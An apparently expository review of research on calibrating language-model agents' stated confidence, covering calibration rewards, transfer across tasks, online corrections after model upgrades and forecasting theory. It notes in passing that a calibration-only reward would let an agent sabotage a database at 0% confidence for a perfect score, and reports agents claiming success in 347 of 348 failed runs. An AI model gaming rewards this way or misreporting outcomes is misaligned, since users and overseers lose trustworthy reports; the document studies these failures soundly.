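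| Model | Average error without the history | Average error with the history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14 points | 16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 points | 29 points |
| GLM-5 | 10 points | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 28 points | 18 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 points | 59 points |

For 15 of the 18 models, estimates were worse with the history than without it. The unreliable comments partly explain this, and each session had only two or three questions per subject. In a separate test with 398 questions and correct labels, the average error was 1 point for GPT-5.5 and half a point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 16.5 points for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Strong models can therefore count their successes by subject if the record is clean. It is still safer to calculate the rates outside the model and give them to it, because all 18 models could repeat a table of their true success rates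 without error.

Repeating a table is much easier than using it. The models in this experiment answered each question without seeing any table, so the results don't show whether one would have changed their confidence or their decisions. A table based on few outcomes may also be a poor guide. Yin and colleagues tested models that could use tools, using their results on four questions in each subject to predict their results on the next four. Separate rates for each subject predicted better than a single overall rate in only two of six cases. Shrinking the rates toward the overall average before putting them in the prompt would reduce this problem.

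Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent its true success rates in some runs, false rates in others and no rates in the rest. Suppose the agent normally states 70% on migrations and succeeds on half of them. If its average estimate fell toward 50% when the prompt included the true rate, and rose toward 90% when the prompt included a false rate of 90%, the agent would be using the record. The test should also measure AUROC within each task type, to check whether the agent is just copying 50% onto every migration.

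## Can training build in the correction, and does it carry over to new tasks?

A record in the context helps only if the model uses it. Training builds the correction into the model's weights instead, usually by reinforcement learning.

### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Ordinary training of this kind pays 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, whatever confidence the model stated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for miscalibration. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and then its confidence c, and earns

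reward = Y − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The average penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals p(1 − p) + (c − p)². Subtracting this from the average payment for accuracy, p, gives

expected reward = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c = p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. That reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. For a migration with a 50% chance of success, an agent that states 50% gets an average reward of 0.25. If better work raised the chance to 80% and the agent stated 80%, its average reward would be 0.64.

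Training with the penalty alone would be dangerous, because an agent could delete the database, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Adding the reward for accuracy prevents this, but only if the penalty has a limit. With a logarithmic penalty, which has none, sabotage at 0% confidence scores 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An honest attempt would score better than sabotage only if its chance of success were above about 65%.

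Even the squared penalty weakens the incentive to improve on hard tasks. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the ordinary reward but only 0.03 to the reward with the squared penalty. Xuan and colleagues trained a small search agent with the same formula, and it lost half its accuracy, possibly for this reason.

Damani and colleagues lost almost no accuracy with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. In two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

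| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 points | 0.58 |
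| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

On the six unfamiliar sets, the ordinary reward raised the calibration error from 40 to 46 points while accuracy barely changed. This is better evidence that such rewards harm calibration than tests of finished models, because it compares the same model before and after training. RLCR halved the error on these sets to 21 points, which is still large. Its AUROC was almost the same as on HotpotQA, so the model still ranked its answers by confidence about as well, although the level of its confidence was wrong.

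Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the prompt, which told the RLCR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. When the model trained with the ordinary reward wrote the same kind of analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model's error was only 9 points even without the analysis.

RLCR's results were less impressive in a second experiment, on mathematics. It reduced the calibration error from 26 to 10 points, but the separate judging model was equally well calibrated and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

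### Scoring each step against the final outcome

RLCR scores one confidence per answer, but an agent may state its confidence at every step, long before it knows the outcome. Hathidara scores each confidence against the outcome of the whole run, using the reward 1 − (c − Y)² described earlier. The agent also gets a small reward for stating its confidence in the right format. Most versions add another for keeping the confidences away from 0% and 100% or spreading them out.

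The first experiments used recorded runs of a Qwen2.5-7B agent in three text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and shopping in WebShop. The table compares the agent's confidence with a formula that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and length only | After training, with their effect removed |
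|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, the formula predicted success better than the trained agent did, again because failing runs tend to be long. But the trained agent had learned more than the link between length and failure, since its AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81 with the effect of step number and length removed, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.50. The WebShop figures are the least certain because they depend on about 20 successes.

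The form of the calibration reward hardly affected discrimination. Six forms gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop, compared with 0.56 when training rewarded only task performance. One of the six penalized the distance between confidence and outcome, |c − Y|. That rule isn't proper, because an agent with a 60% chance of success does best by stating 100%. AUROC can't detect the resulting miscalibration, so the similar scores don't show that every calibration reward works equally well.

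Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. ECE fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. A control that rewarded only the format did not improve calibration.

Most of this drop came from the agent lowering its confidence overall. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its Brier score over all steps fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but the constant guess of 5.7% described earlier scores 0.054. Discrimination improved less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the success rate on the tenth of these steps where the agent was most confident rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

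The extra reward for moderate confidence may explain some of the remaining error. In one version it was 0.4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence. This moves the confidence that earns the most reward from the true chance of success, p, to (p + 0.2)/1.4. An agent would then do best by stating 14% when it has no chance of success and 18% when it has a 5.7% chance. The average after training with this version was 16%. The extra reward kept the agent's stated confidence from moving to 0% or 100%, but it also rewarded slight overconfidence on tasks the agent usually fails.

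The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. In a test without random sampling, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks. Training raised AUROC at the first step, before the environment had responded to any of the agent's actions, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Training did not reliably improve how well the agent's confidence distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task. AUROC for this comparison over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards.

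The training method makes this result more likely. The agent attempts each task six times, and if all six attempts fail, the reward lowers its confidence at every step of that task. This teaches the agent to recognize tasks it is likely to fail, but it can learn to recognize a failing attempt only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. An agent trained this way on migrations might learn which ones to decline, but not when to abandon one it has started.

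In live TextWorld games, the agent got better in the early steps at telling which attempts would succeed. AUROC within a task rose from 0.48 to 0.51, but a control trained with a reward for format alone reached 0.52, so the calibration reward may not have caused the gain. In live WebShop runs, the agent succeeded about 1% of the time, too rarely to measure any change.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

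*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's judgement of the task separately from its judgement of the attempt. The model states its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. During training, it makes several attempts at each problem. It earns a reward for matching the first number to the share of all attempts that succeeded, and another for matching the second to the result of that particular attempt. If five of eight attempts succeed, the target for the first number is 62.5% in all eight, while the target for the second is 100% in the five that succeeded and 0% in the three that failed.

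The choice of target matters more for the second number because, after reasoning, a shared target would teach the model to ignore any sign that its own answer is wrong. Before reasoning, the model can't know which attempt will succeed, so the individual results average out to the same 62.5% and only add noise.

Finlay and colleagues tested this by swapping the two targets. They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems, and also trained the same models with a simplified form of RLCR. These are the ECEs of the confidence stated after the answer, in points:

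| Questions | 7B, RLCR | 7B, swapped | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, RLCR | 30B, swapped | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 14.9 | 12.3 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | 16.1 | 12.8 | 8.2 | 14.4 | 25.6 | 11.1 |
| SimpleQA | 54.6 | 52.9 | 29.6 | 43.7 | 53.6 | 39.9 |

CALIBER had the lowest error of the three methods in all six tests outside mathematics. The mathematics results make every method look somewhat better than it is, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to keep.

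These lower errors didn't always make the confidence useful. The 7B model answered 38% of the GPQA questions correctly, so stating 38% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.236, slightly better than CALIBER's 0.246. On SimpleQA, where both models were right only 5% of the time, a constant 5% would have scored about 0.05, compared with CALIBER's 0.16 and 0.21. CALIBER did much better against a constant guess on TriviaQA, scoring 0.17 for both models, when the guess would have scored 0.23 for the smaller model and 0.25 for the larger.

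Training a model to state its confidence only before reasoning can cause a similar problem. In the same comparison, a 30B model trained that way had an ECE of 2.3 points on mathematics but an AUROC of 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished the problems it would get right from those it would get wrong.

Reasoning moved CALIBER's confidence slightly in the right direction. Outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence after reasoning was 5 points higher than before when its answer was right and 4 points lower when it was wrong.

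CALIBER also shows that training can be sensitive to when rewards are introduced. When Finlay and colleagues introduced all the rewards together, the first estimates collapsed to a handful of values. All attempts at a problem share one target for the first estimate, so its reward varies little between attempts and the other rewards overwhelm it. The team therefore trained the first estimate alone for 400 of the 500 steps with the 7B model, and for 100 with the larger one.

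### What does the model learn about itself?

Calibration usually gets worse outside the training material, and an experiment with ten small open models suggests why. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained the models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Accuracy here means the probability a model gives to the correct option. The models made each prediction before answering, and they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

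On topics left out of training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with true accuracy. The correlation for the untrained models' stated confidence was only 0.04. (The two numbers come from different methods, since the trained models gave their predictions through an added output instead of writing them.)

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the model's *consistency*, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if the favored option is correct and 1% if another one is.

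The trained models followed accuracy on familiar material and consistency elsewhere. For Qwen3.5-9B, these were the correlations with its predictions:

| Training and test material | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test problems were similar to the training problems, with a difficulty between levels the model had already seen. The medical test covered new specialties. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in science or medicine, their predictions also shifted to tracking consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

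Consistency is a reasonable guide if a model is usually right when it is sure, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Qwen3.5-9B predicted high accuracy on many medical questions that it reliably got wrong. It never predicted less than 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its true accuracy was often close to zero.

An agent could have the same problem with migrations. Suppose it always converts dates in a way that loses the time zone. It would choose that conversion with high confidence each time, and calibration training on other tasks would give it no reason to be less confident, but a record of ten failed migrations would. The experiment used small models and questions that tested only recall, so an agent that reasons and runs tests might catch more of its repeated errors.

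### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

Training on one kind of task can even make calibration worse on another. *Confidence is Not Universal*, presented at ICML in 2026, divides tasks into a family that mainly requires reasoning and one that mainly requires finding or copying information. Calibration training carried over to other tasks in the same family. But training on retrieval did not help with reasoning, and training across the two families reduced calibration and accuracy.

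The paper's explanation is that confidence means something different in each family. The main risk is a mistake in the steps on a reasoning task and looking in the wrong place on a retrieval task. The paper proposes separating confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the evidence is. With this change, ordinary training on examples carried over between the families again.

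For a migration, the agent could separately estimate whether it had found every program that uses the old database and whether its conversion was right. The user would then also know what to check. But if the record contains only success or failure, the agent can't tell from it which estimate was wrong, so correcting them separately would require diagnosing each failure.

Calibration training sometimes carries over across this division. RLCR trained on HotpotQA questions that involved finding evidence in paragraphs, yet its average calibration improved on six datasets that included mathematics and science, though that average could hide a failure on one of them. CALIBER learned from mathematics and improved calibration on trivia. The better transfer might be because HotpotQA requires some reasoning as well as retrieval, or because both methods used reinforcement learning with written reasoning.

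*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the more pessimistic view. Its small predictors, trained on a model's internal activity, showed no stable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics, though they did carry over between similar sets of questions.

### Why do some studies report good transfer?

Some successful tests covered only one family of tasks. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had two small models answer each school mathematics problem ten times, then trained them to state the share of answers that were right. For Llama 3.2 3B, ECE fell from 21 to 6 points on similar problems, from 47 to 18 on harder mathematics and from 23 to 6 on science questions, all of them reasoning tasks. Accuracy on the harder mathematics also rose by 15 points, which could account for about half of the drop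 in ECE there. The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved less on the harder problems, where its ECE fell from 38 to 26 points, and its AUROC stayed at 0.60.

Other studies measured only ranking, which seems to carry over to new tasks better than the level of confidence. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a separate model to judge other models' answers. Its AUROC was 0.875 on benchmarks left out of training and 0.877 on those included. It averaged 0.81 on 13 models whose answers it had never seen and 0.86 on familiar ones. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a judge with a high score can still be overconfident about every answer.

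In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. ECE on new questions of these kinds fell from 42–75 points to 4–8. They then tested the model on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). Another version had also learned to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

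| Unfamiliar questions | ECE before | ECE after | ECE, both exercises | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC, both exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 10 points | 18 points | 13 points | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 23 points | 18 points | 15 points | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 33 points | 20 points | 15 points | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Ranking improved on all three sets, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA, where the error was already small. Training that lowers confidence will look successful on any new task where the model was very overconfident, even if it teaches the model nothing about that task. Training on both confidence ratings and comparisons helped more than training on ratings alone. Training only on comparisons did not improve the ratings, so the two skills seem partly separate.

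How Steyvers and colleagues made their training examples also helps explain why the level of confidence transfers badly. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how often the model gave its most common one, and converted this consistency into the accuracy observed at that level of consistency. Models trained without the conversion ranked their answers about as well as those trained with it, but had errors of 23 to 40 points instead of 4 to 8. Consistency can be measured on any task, as Yax and colleagues also found, but converting it into a success rate requires outcomes from similar tasks.

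Several shorter tests fit this account. *TAC*, a method in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), reduced ECE by about 14 points on question sets it had not been fitted to, with almost no change in AUROC. Transfer was weakest when one of the sets was PopQA, which has many obscure subjects. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found that training on whether answers were actually correct beat other methods on trivia but lost its advantage on biomedical questions. Transfer worked better in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), where a separate calibrator trained on mathematics remained well calibrated on factual questions. The calibrator was less reliable on models late in RLCR training, probably because that training had changed their internal activity.

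Almost all this evidence comes from question answering. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so those experiments don't show whether an agent trained on household tasks would be calibrated on shopping tasks. An agent trained to be calibrated on test-writing therefore still needs its confidence on migrations checked against how many succeed. If it states 60% confidence and half succeed, a log-odds shift of −0.41 would correct the average without further training.

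## How does a correction keep up when tasks or models change?

A correction learned from past outcomes depends on the relationship between the agent's confidence and its success staying the same. Three kinds of change can alter that relationship, and each makes a different part of the record outdated.

| Change | What becomes outdated | What usually stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| A new mix of tasks | Averages over several task types | Corrections for single types |
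| Harder tasks within a type | That type's success rate and correction | Corrections for other types |
| A new model or new tools | All success rates and corrections | The relative difficulty of tasks |

The mix of tasks within a type can also change. In the earlier record of 100 migrations, half were on small databases, where the agent succeeded 78% of the time, and half were on large ones, where it succeeded 22% of the time. Correcting every estimate to 50% was therefore right on average. If four in five of the next migrations are on large databases, the agent will succeed on only 33% overall, even if its success rate for each size stays the same. Separate corrections for each size would still be right.

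When tasks get harder, a correction stays more accurate if the agent notices the added difficulty. The earlier log-odds shift corrects 70% to 50% and 50% to 30%. If the agent lowers its estimate to 50% on harder migrations, the corrected 30% may be about right. If it keeps stating 70%, the corrected estimate stays at 50%, however low the success rate falls.

A change in the mix of tasks is the easiest to detect because it is visible before any outcomes arrive. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied small models that pick one of several listed options, such as the topic of a news story. They compared how often a model picked each option in the last 50 cases with the usual frequencies. This test detected 95–99% of the changes in mix, which detectors based on the model's confidence or on the content of the text had missed. For an agent, one can count the task types directly.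 If half its tasks used to be migrations and 38 of the last 50 were, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

A new mix of topics harmed calibration less than new kinds of task did. After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) was 2–4 points on familiar tasks, 4–5 points with a new mix of news topics, and 8–17 points on unfamiliar subjects. Correcting the errors on unfamiliar subjects requires new outcomes.

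### A correction that updates after every outcome

Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, describes a method for a coordinator, a program that gives the same task to several models and chooses among their answers. The coordinator corrects each model's confidence and uses the result to weight that model's vote. The models never see the corrections, so their own estimates don't change. The method has five steps:

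1. Sort each model's stated confidences into three bands: below 33%, 33–67% and above 67%.
2. For each model and band, keep one running average of the outcomes and another of the stated confidences. After each outcome, set both to 0.96 × old average + 0.04 × new value.
3. Divide the average outcome by the average confidence to get a correction factor. If they are 60% and 90%, the factor is 0.67.
4. Shrink this factor toward the model's average factor over all its bands. With n outcomes in the band, the band's own factor gets a weight of n/(n + 100).
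5. Multiply the model's next stated confidence in that band by the result, with a limit of 100%.

For example, a band with 25 outcomes gets a weight of 0.2. If its own factor is 0.50 and the model's average factor is 0.80, the coordinator uses a factor of 0.74 and corrects a stated confidence of 90% to 67%.

Unlike a log-odds shift, a correction factor can lower a stated confidence of 100%, but it works badly for an underconfident agent. An agent that states 70% confidence on test-writing tasks and succeeds on 90% of them gets a factor of 1.29, which would turn a stated 90% into 116%. Capping the result gives 100%, whereas a log-odds shift would give 97%.

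### How long does the correction take to catch up?

Suppose an agent states 70% on every migration and succeeds on 35%, until an upgrade raises its success rate to 60%. After n further outcomes, the running average of outcomes will on average have reached

60% − 25 points × 0.96ⁿ

Each outcome shrinks the remaining gap by 4%, so the average closes half the gap after 17 outcomes (0.96¹⁷ is about 0.5) and stands at 47.5%. At three migrations a week, that takes almost six weeks. An ordinary average that already included 100 outcomes would need another 100 to close half the gap.

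A larger weight on each new outcome makes the average adjust to a change sooner but also makes it noisier. With a weight of w and a success rate of p, the average's standard deviation settles at √(p(1 − p) × w/(2 − w)).

| Weight on each new outcome | Outcomes to close half the gap | Outcomes to close 90% of it | Standard deviation at a 60% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 229 | 3.5 points |
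| 0.04 | 17 | 56 | 7 points |
| 0.08 | 8 | 28 | 10 points |
| 0.16 | 4 | 13 | 14 points |

The date of a model upgrade is often known, so one can give the old record less weight immediately. If the old rate of 35% then counts as only ten outcomes, ten new outcomes move the estimate halfway from 35% to the newly observed rate. If all outcomes after the upgrade have equal weight, the noise in the estimate keeps shrinking as the record grows.

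The upgrade may also change how the agent states its confidence. If the new version states 85% confidence on the same migrations, the old correction factor of 0.5 immediately gives 43%. That increase comes only from the higher stated confidence, not from the new version's better work. MARGIN also adapts to such changes because it keeps a running average of confidence.

### Why failures should not count more

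Updating faster after failures may seem prudent, but Armstrong proves that it biases the estimate. Let u be the weight of a success, d the weight of a failure and p the true success rate. The running average μ stops drifting when the upward and downward steps balance:

p × u × (1 − μ) = (1 − p) × d × μ

Rearranging this gives

μ/(1 − μ) = (u/d) × p/(1 − p)

The average therefore settles at the true rate only if u = d. If failures count twice as much as successes, the estimated odds are half the true odds. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time will appear to succeed 43% of the time, and recording more outcomes won't remove the error.

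The proof assumes independent outcomes and a constant success rate, but the bias also appeared in practice. In one test, Armstrong kept the same programs and made their grading stricter. ECE was 2.9 points with equal weights of 0.04, and 27.4 points with weights of 0.02 for successes and 0.08 for failures. A user who wants more caution can instead require a higher chance of success before letting the agent act, which leaves the estimate unbiased.

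### Tests with a new workload

Armstrong compared MARGIN with five other methods that update from outcomes, using nine models. Each method learned from one set of questions, then kept what it had learned and continued learning on another set. The coding tests went from simple exercises in HumanEval or MBPP to hard ones in BigCodeBench. Other tests went from science to business questions, or from school to competition mathematics.

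Online Platt scaling adjusts its slope and shift slightly after each outcome. The decayed histogram keeps a running success rate in each of ten confidence bins, with a weight of 0.02 on new outcomes. The other three methods use each model's last 200 outcomes. These are the ECEs on the new questions, in points:

| Method | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MBPP to BigCodeBench | Science to business | School to competition mathematics |
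|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.8 | 66.8 | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| MARGIN | 13.0 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Online Platt scaling | 15.3 | 13.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Decayed histogram | 28.1 | 25.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Last 200, success rate by bin | 41.1 | 37.9 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Last 200, success rate divided by confidence | 41.4 | 38.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Last 200, success rate only | 43.5 | 40.4 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

MARGIN was clearly better than all five methods in both coding tests. On the business questions, its lead over online Platt scaling could be due to chance. In mathematics, so could its lead over every method except online Platt scaling. All the methods received feedback on whether each model's answer was right, and MARGIN did much worse when it received feedback only on the answer it selected.

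Much of MARGIN's advantage comes from how quickly it discounts old outcomes. BigCodeBench had only about 130 new outcomes per model, too few to replace a window of 200. Old outcomes made up about two thirds of that window on average, compared with about a fifth of the weight in MARGIN's running averages. When each new outcome had a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.04, MARGIN's error after HumanEval was 23 points, worse than online Platt scaling. Using one band instead of three, or removing the shrinkage, changed the coding results by less than 0.1 points.

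MARGIN lost its advantage when all the methods started without an earlier record. In that test, on BigCodeBench with 18 models, online Platt scaling had an error 4 points lower than MARGIN's, and the three window methods had errors 8 to 9 points lower. This is probably because MARGIN starts each running average at the middle of its band, which is 83% for the top band, and new outcomes move the average away from this value slowly. Giving the nth outcome a weight of 1/n until n reaches 25 would avoid the problem.

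The corrections also helped the coordinator choose a working program more often, on 92% of MBPP tasks instead of 88% and on 28% of BigCodeBench tasks instead of 14%. Before correction, when only one of two models had solved a BigCodeBench task, the more confident model was the right one only 42% of the time. After correction, it was right 63% of the time, because the correction gave less weight to models that were confident but often wrong.

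### What can a forecaster guarantee?

To study whether a forecaster can stay calibrated however its tasks change, mathematicians model forecasting as a game against an opponent. On each round, the forecaster states a probability and the opponent, who knows all earlier forecasts and outcomes, chooses the outcome at the same moment. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who may choose its forecasts partly at random can bring its calibration error as close to zero as desired, whatever the opponent does.

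The forecaster has to choose its forecasts partly at random. If the opponent can predict each forecast, it can make the task fail whenever the forecast is 50% or higher and succeed otherwise, so every forecast will be off by at least 50 points. Choosing at random between two neighbouring values, such as 49% and 51%, prevents this because the opponent can't tell which side of 50% the forecast will be on.

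The guarantee takes effect slowly. Foster and Vohra's bound on the total error over T forecasts grows as T^(2/3), so the bound on the average error shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many forecasts. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowers the exponent for the total error from 0.667 to 0.663, which reduces the factor of eight to about 7.8. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) notes that even fair coin flips produce a total error that grows as √T, so no further improvement can bring the factor below four.

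A forecaster can meet this guarantee using only past forecasts and outcomes, without knowing anything about the tasks. It can be calibrated but lack discrimination, like the earlier forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day. It can also be wrong for long periods. Suppose the agent succeeds at 35% of 100 migrations before the upgrade and 60% of 100 after it. A constant forecast of 47.5% is perfectly calibrated over all 200 but off by 12.5 points in each half.

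Foster and Hart's simple correction, which replaces each stated confidence with the past success rate at that confidence, has a different guarantee. In the long run, its Brier score is at least as good as the score from replacing each stated confidence with its final success rate. It therefore keeps the forecaster's ability to separate likely successes from likely failures, although the corrected forecasts need not be calibrated. But this guarantee doesn't ensure quick adaptation to the upgrade either. For an agent that always states 70%, the comparison is only with a constant forecast of 47.5%, which is again the final success rate over the 200 migrations.

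Foster and Hart (2026) also prove in *Proper Calibeating* that, in the long run, no fixed rule for responding to calibrated forecasts does better than taking them at face value. Suppose each successful migration gains 1 and each failed one loses 1. Someone who acts on the constant 47.5% forecast declines all 200 migrations and gets 0, whereas attempting them all would lose 10. Attempting only those after the upgrade would gain 20, but the guarantee doesn't cover that comparison because the forecast was the same before and after the upgrade.

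### Applying a predictor to a new agent

Instead of waiting for a new agent's outcomes, developers can use a predictor trained on other agents. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested this on 4,989 runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified. Cao trained the predictor on nine models' runs at a time and applied it to the tenth's. The predictor reads a run in progress and stops the run once the predictor is at least 95% confident of success or of failure.

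On average, the predictor's success predictions stayed well calibrated on new agents, with 97% mean confidence and 95% accuracy. Its failure predictions were overconfident, with 96% mean confidence but only 85% accuracy. Shifting the log-odds to account for each new agent's overall success rate reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.6 to 4.2 points for failure predictions, but barely changed it for success predictions.

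The predictor made large errors on particular agents that don't show in the averages. Of its 235 predictions that GPT-5 mini would succeed, only 78% were right. Correcting for the overall success rate reduced the calibration gap for these predictions only from 19 to 14 points. For predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, a gap of about 11 points remained after correction, but there were only 41 of them. Both gaps persisted when Cao changed the agents used for training and the confidence required to stop a run.

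Cao found no evidence that such errors were widespread and could not confirm either one on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. There, the predictor never became confident enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini, and the result for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to interpret. Still, the GPT-5 mini result shows that correcting for the overall success rate isn't always enough. The correction also used the new agent's actual outcomes, which would not be available when the agent is first used.

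### Adapting without outcomes

Hedna, Strich and colleagues try to avoid the wait for outcomes by using the model's own self-check. Their method, SECL, appears in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026). It watches for a change in how widely the model spreads its token probabilities. After an alarm, it applies the following steps to the next 50 questions:

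1. The model answers and states its confidence.
2. The original model, without any of the new training, judges whether the answer is true or false. SECL compares the probability of "True" with the probabilities for alternative answers.
3. If this self-check and the stated confidence are far enough apart, a small training step moves the stated confidence toward the self-check, aiming for a change of at most 7.5 points.

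Hedna and colleagues gave four small models 2,000 questions, 500 each from school mathematics, academic subjects, science and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with the sets in reverse order | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0 points | 5.0 points | 6.8 points | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.5 points | 8.3 points | 18.9 points | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.222 |
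| Gemma 2 2B | 25.6 points | 5.6 points | 14.9 points | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.254 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 25.1 points | 11.0 points | 17.3 points | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.251 |

ECE fell by 56–78% in the original order, although SECL trained on only 6–26% of the questions. But for three of the four models, the Brier score was close to 0.25, the score for always giving 50% confidence. AUROC also fell for three of the four. The researchers chose the method's settings using results on these same question sets, so the gains might be smaller on new questions.

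The method depends on a good self-check. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-check with the agreement among ten sampled answers, the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B rose to 43 points, far higher than without training. A self-check also can't reveal a change the model has no information about. If a database service changes how it interprets a field, the model may assign the same confidence to its old command as before.

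### When old experience misleads an agent

Silent changes of this kind can make an agent fail by repeating what worked before. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on simulated calendar, task-list and mail services. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the field for an event's participants was called "attendees" or "guests". The agent first completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on the same version or the other one. The services accepted outdated commands without an error message. In one case, the calendar saved an event without its participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the event successfully.

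In some tests, the documentation gave the allowed values of a field but not their meaning, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or lowest. Agents without experience succeeded on 63% of these tasks. Valid experience raised this to 100%, but outdated experience lowered it to 23%. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded on only 26–49% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents without experience succeeded on 88–100%. Experienced agents rarely looked anything up before acting, and they reported success in 347 of the 348 runs that failed with complete documentation.

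More experience made the problem worse, so after a silent change, an estimate based on past outcomes moves in the wrong direction. The last column below shows the estimates from the earlier shrinkage formula, using the agent's successes before the change and a 70% prior weighted as ten outcomes.

| Earlier successes | Success rate after the change | Estimate from the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 73% |
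| 3 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 85% |

The experiment did not measure the agents' stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether they would have become less certain. But they referred to their earlier success before acting as often when it was outdated as when it was valid.

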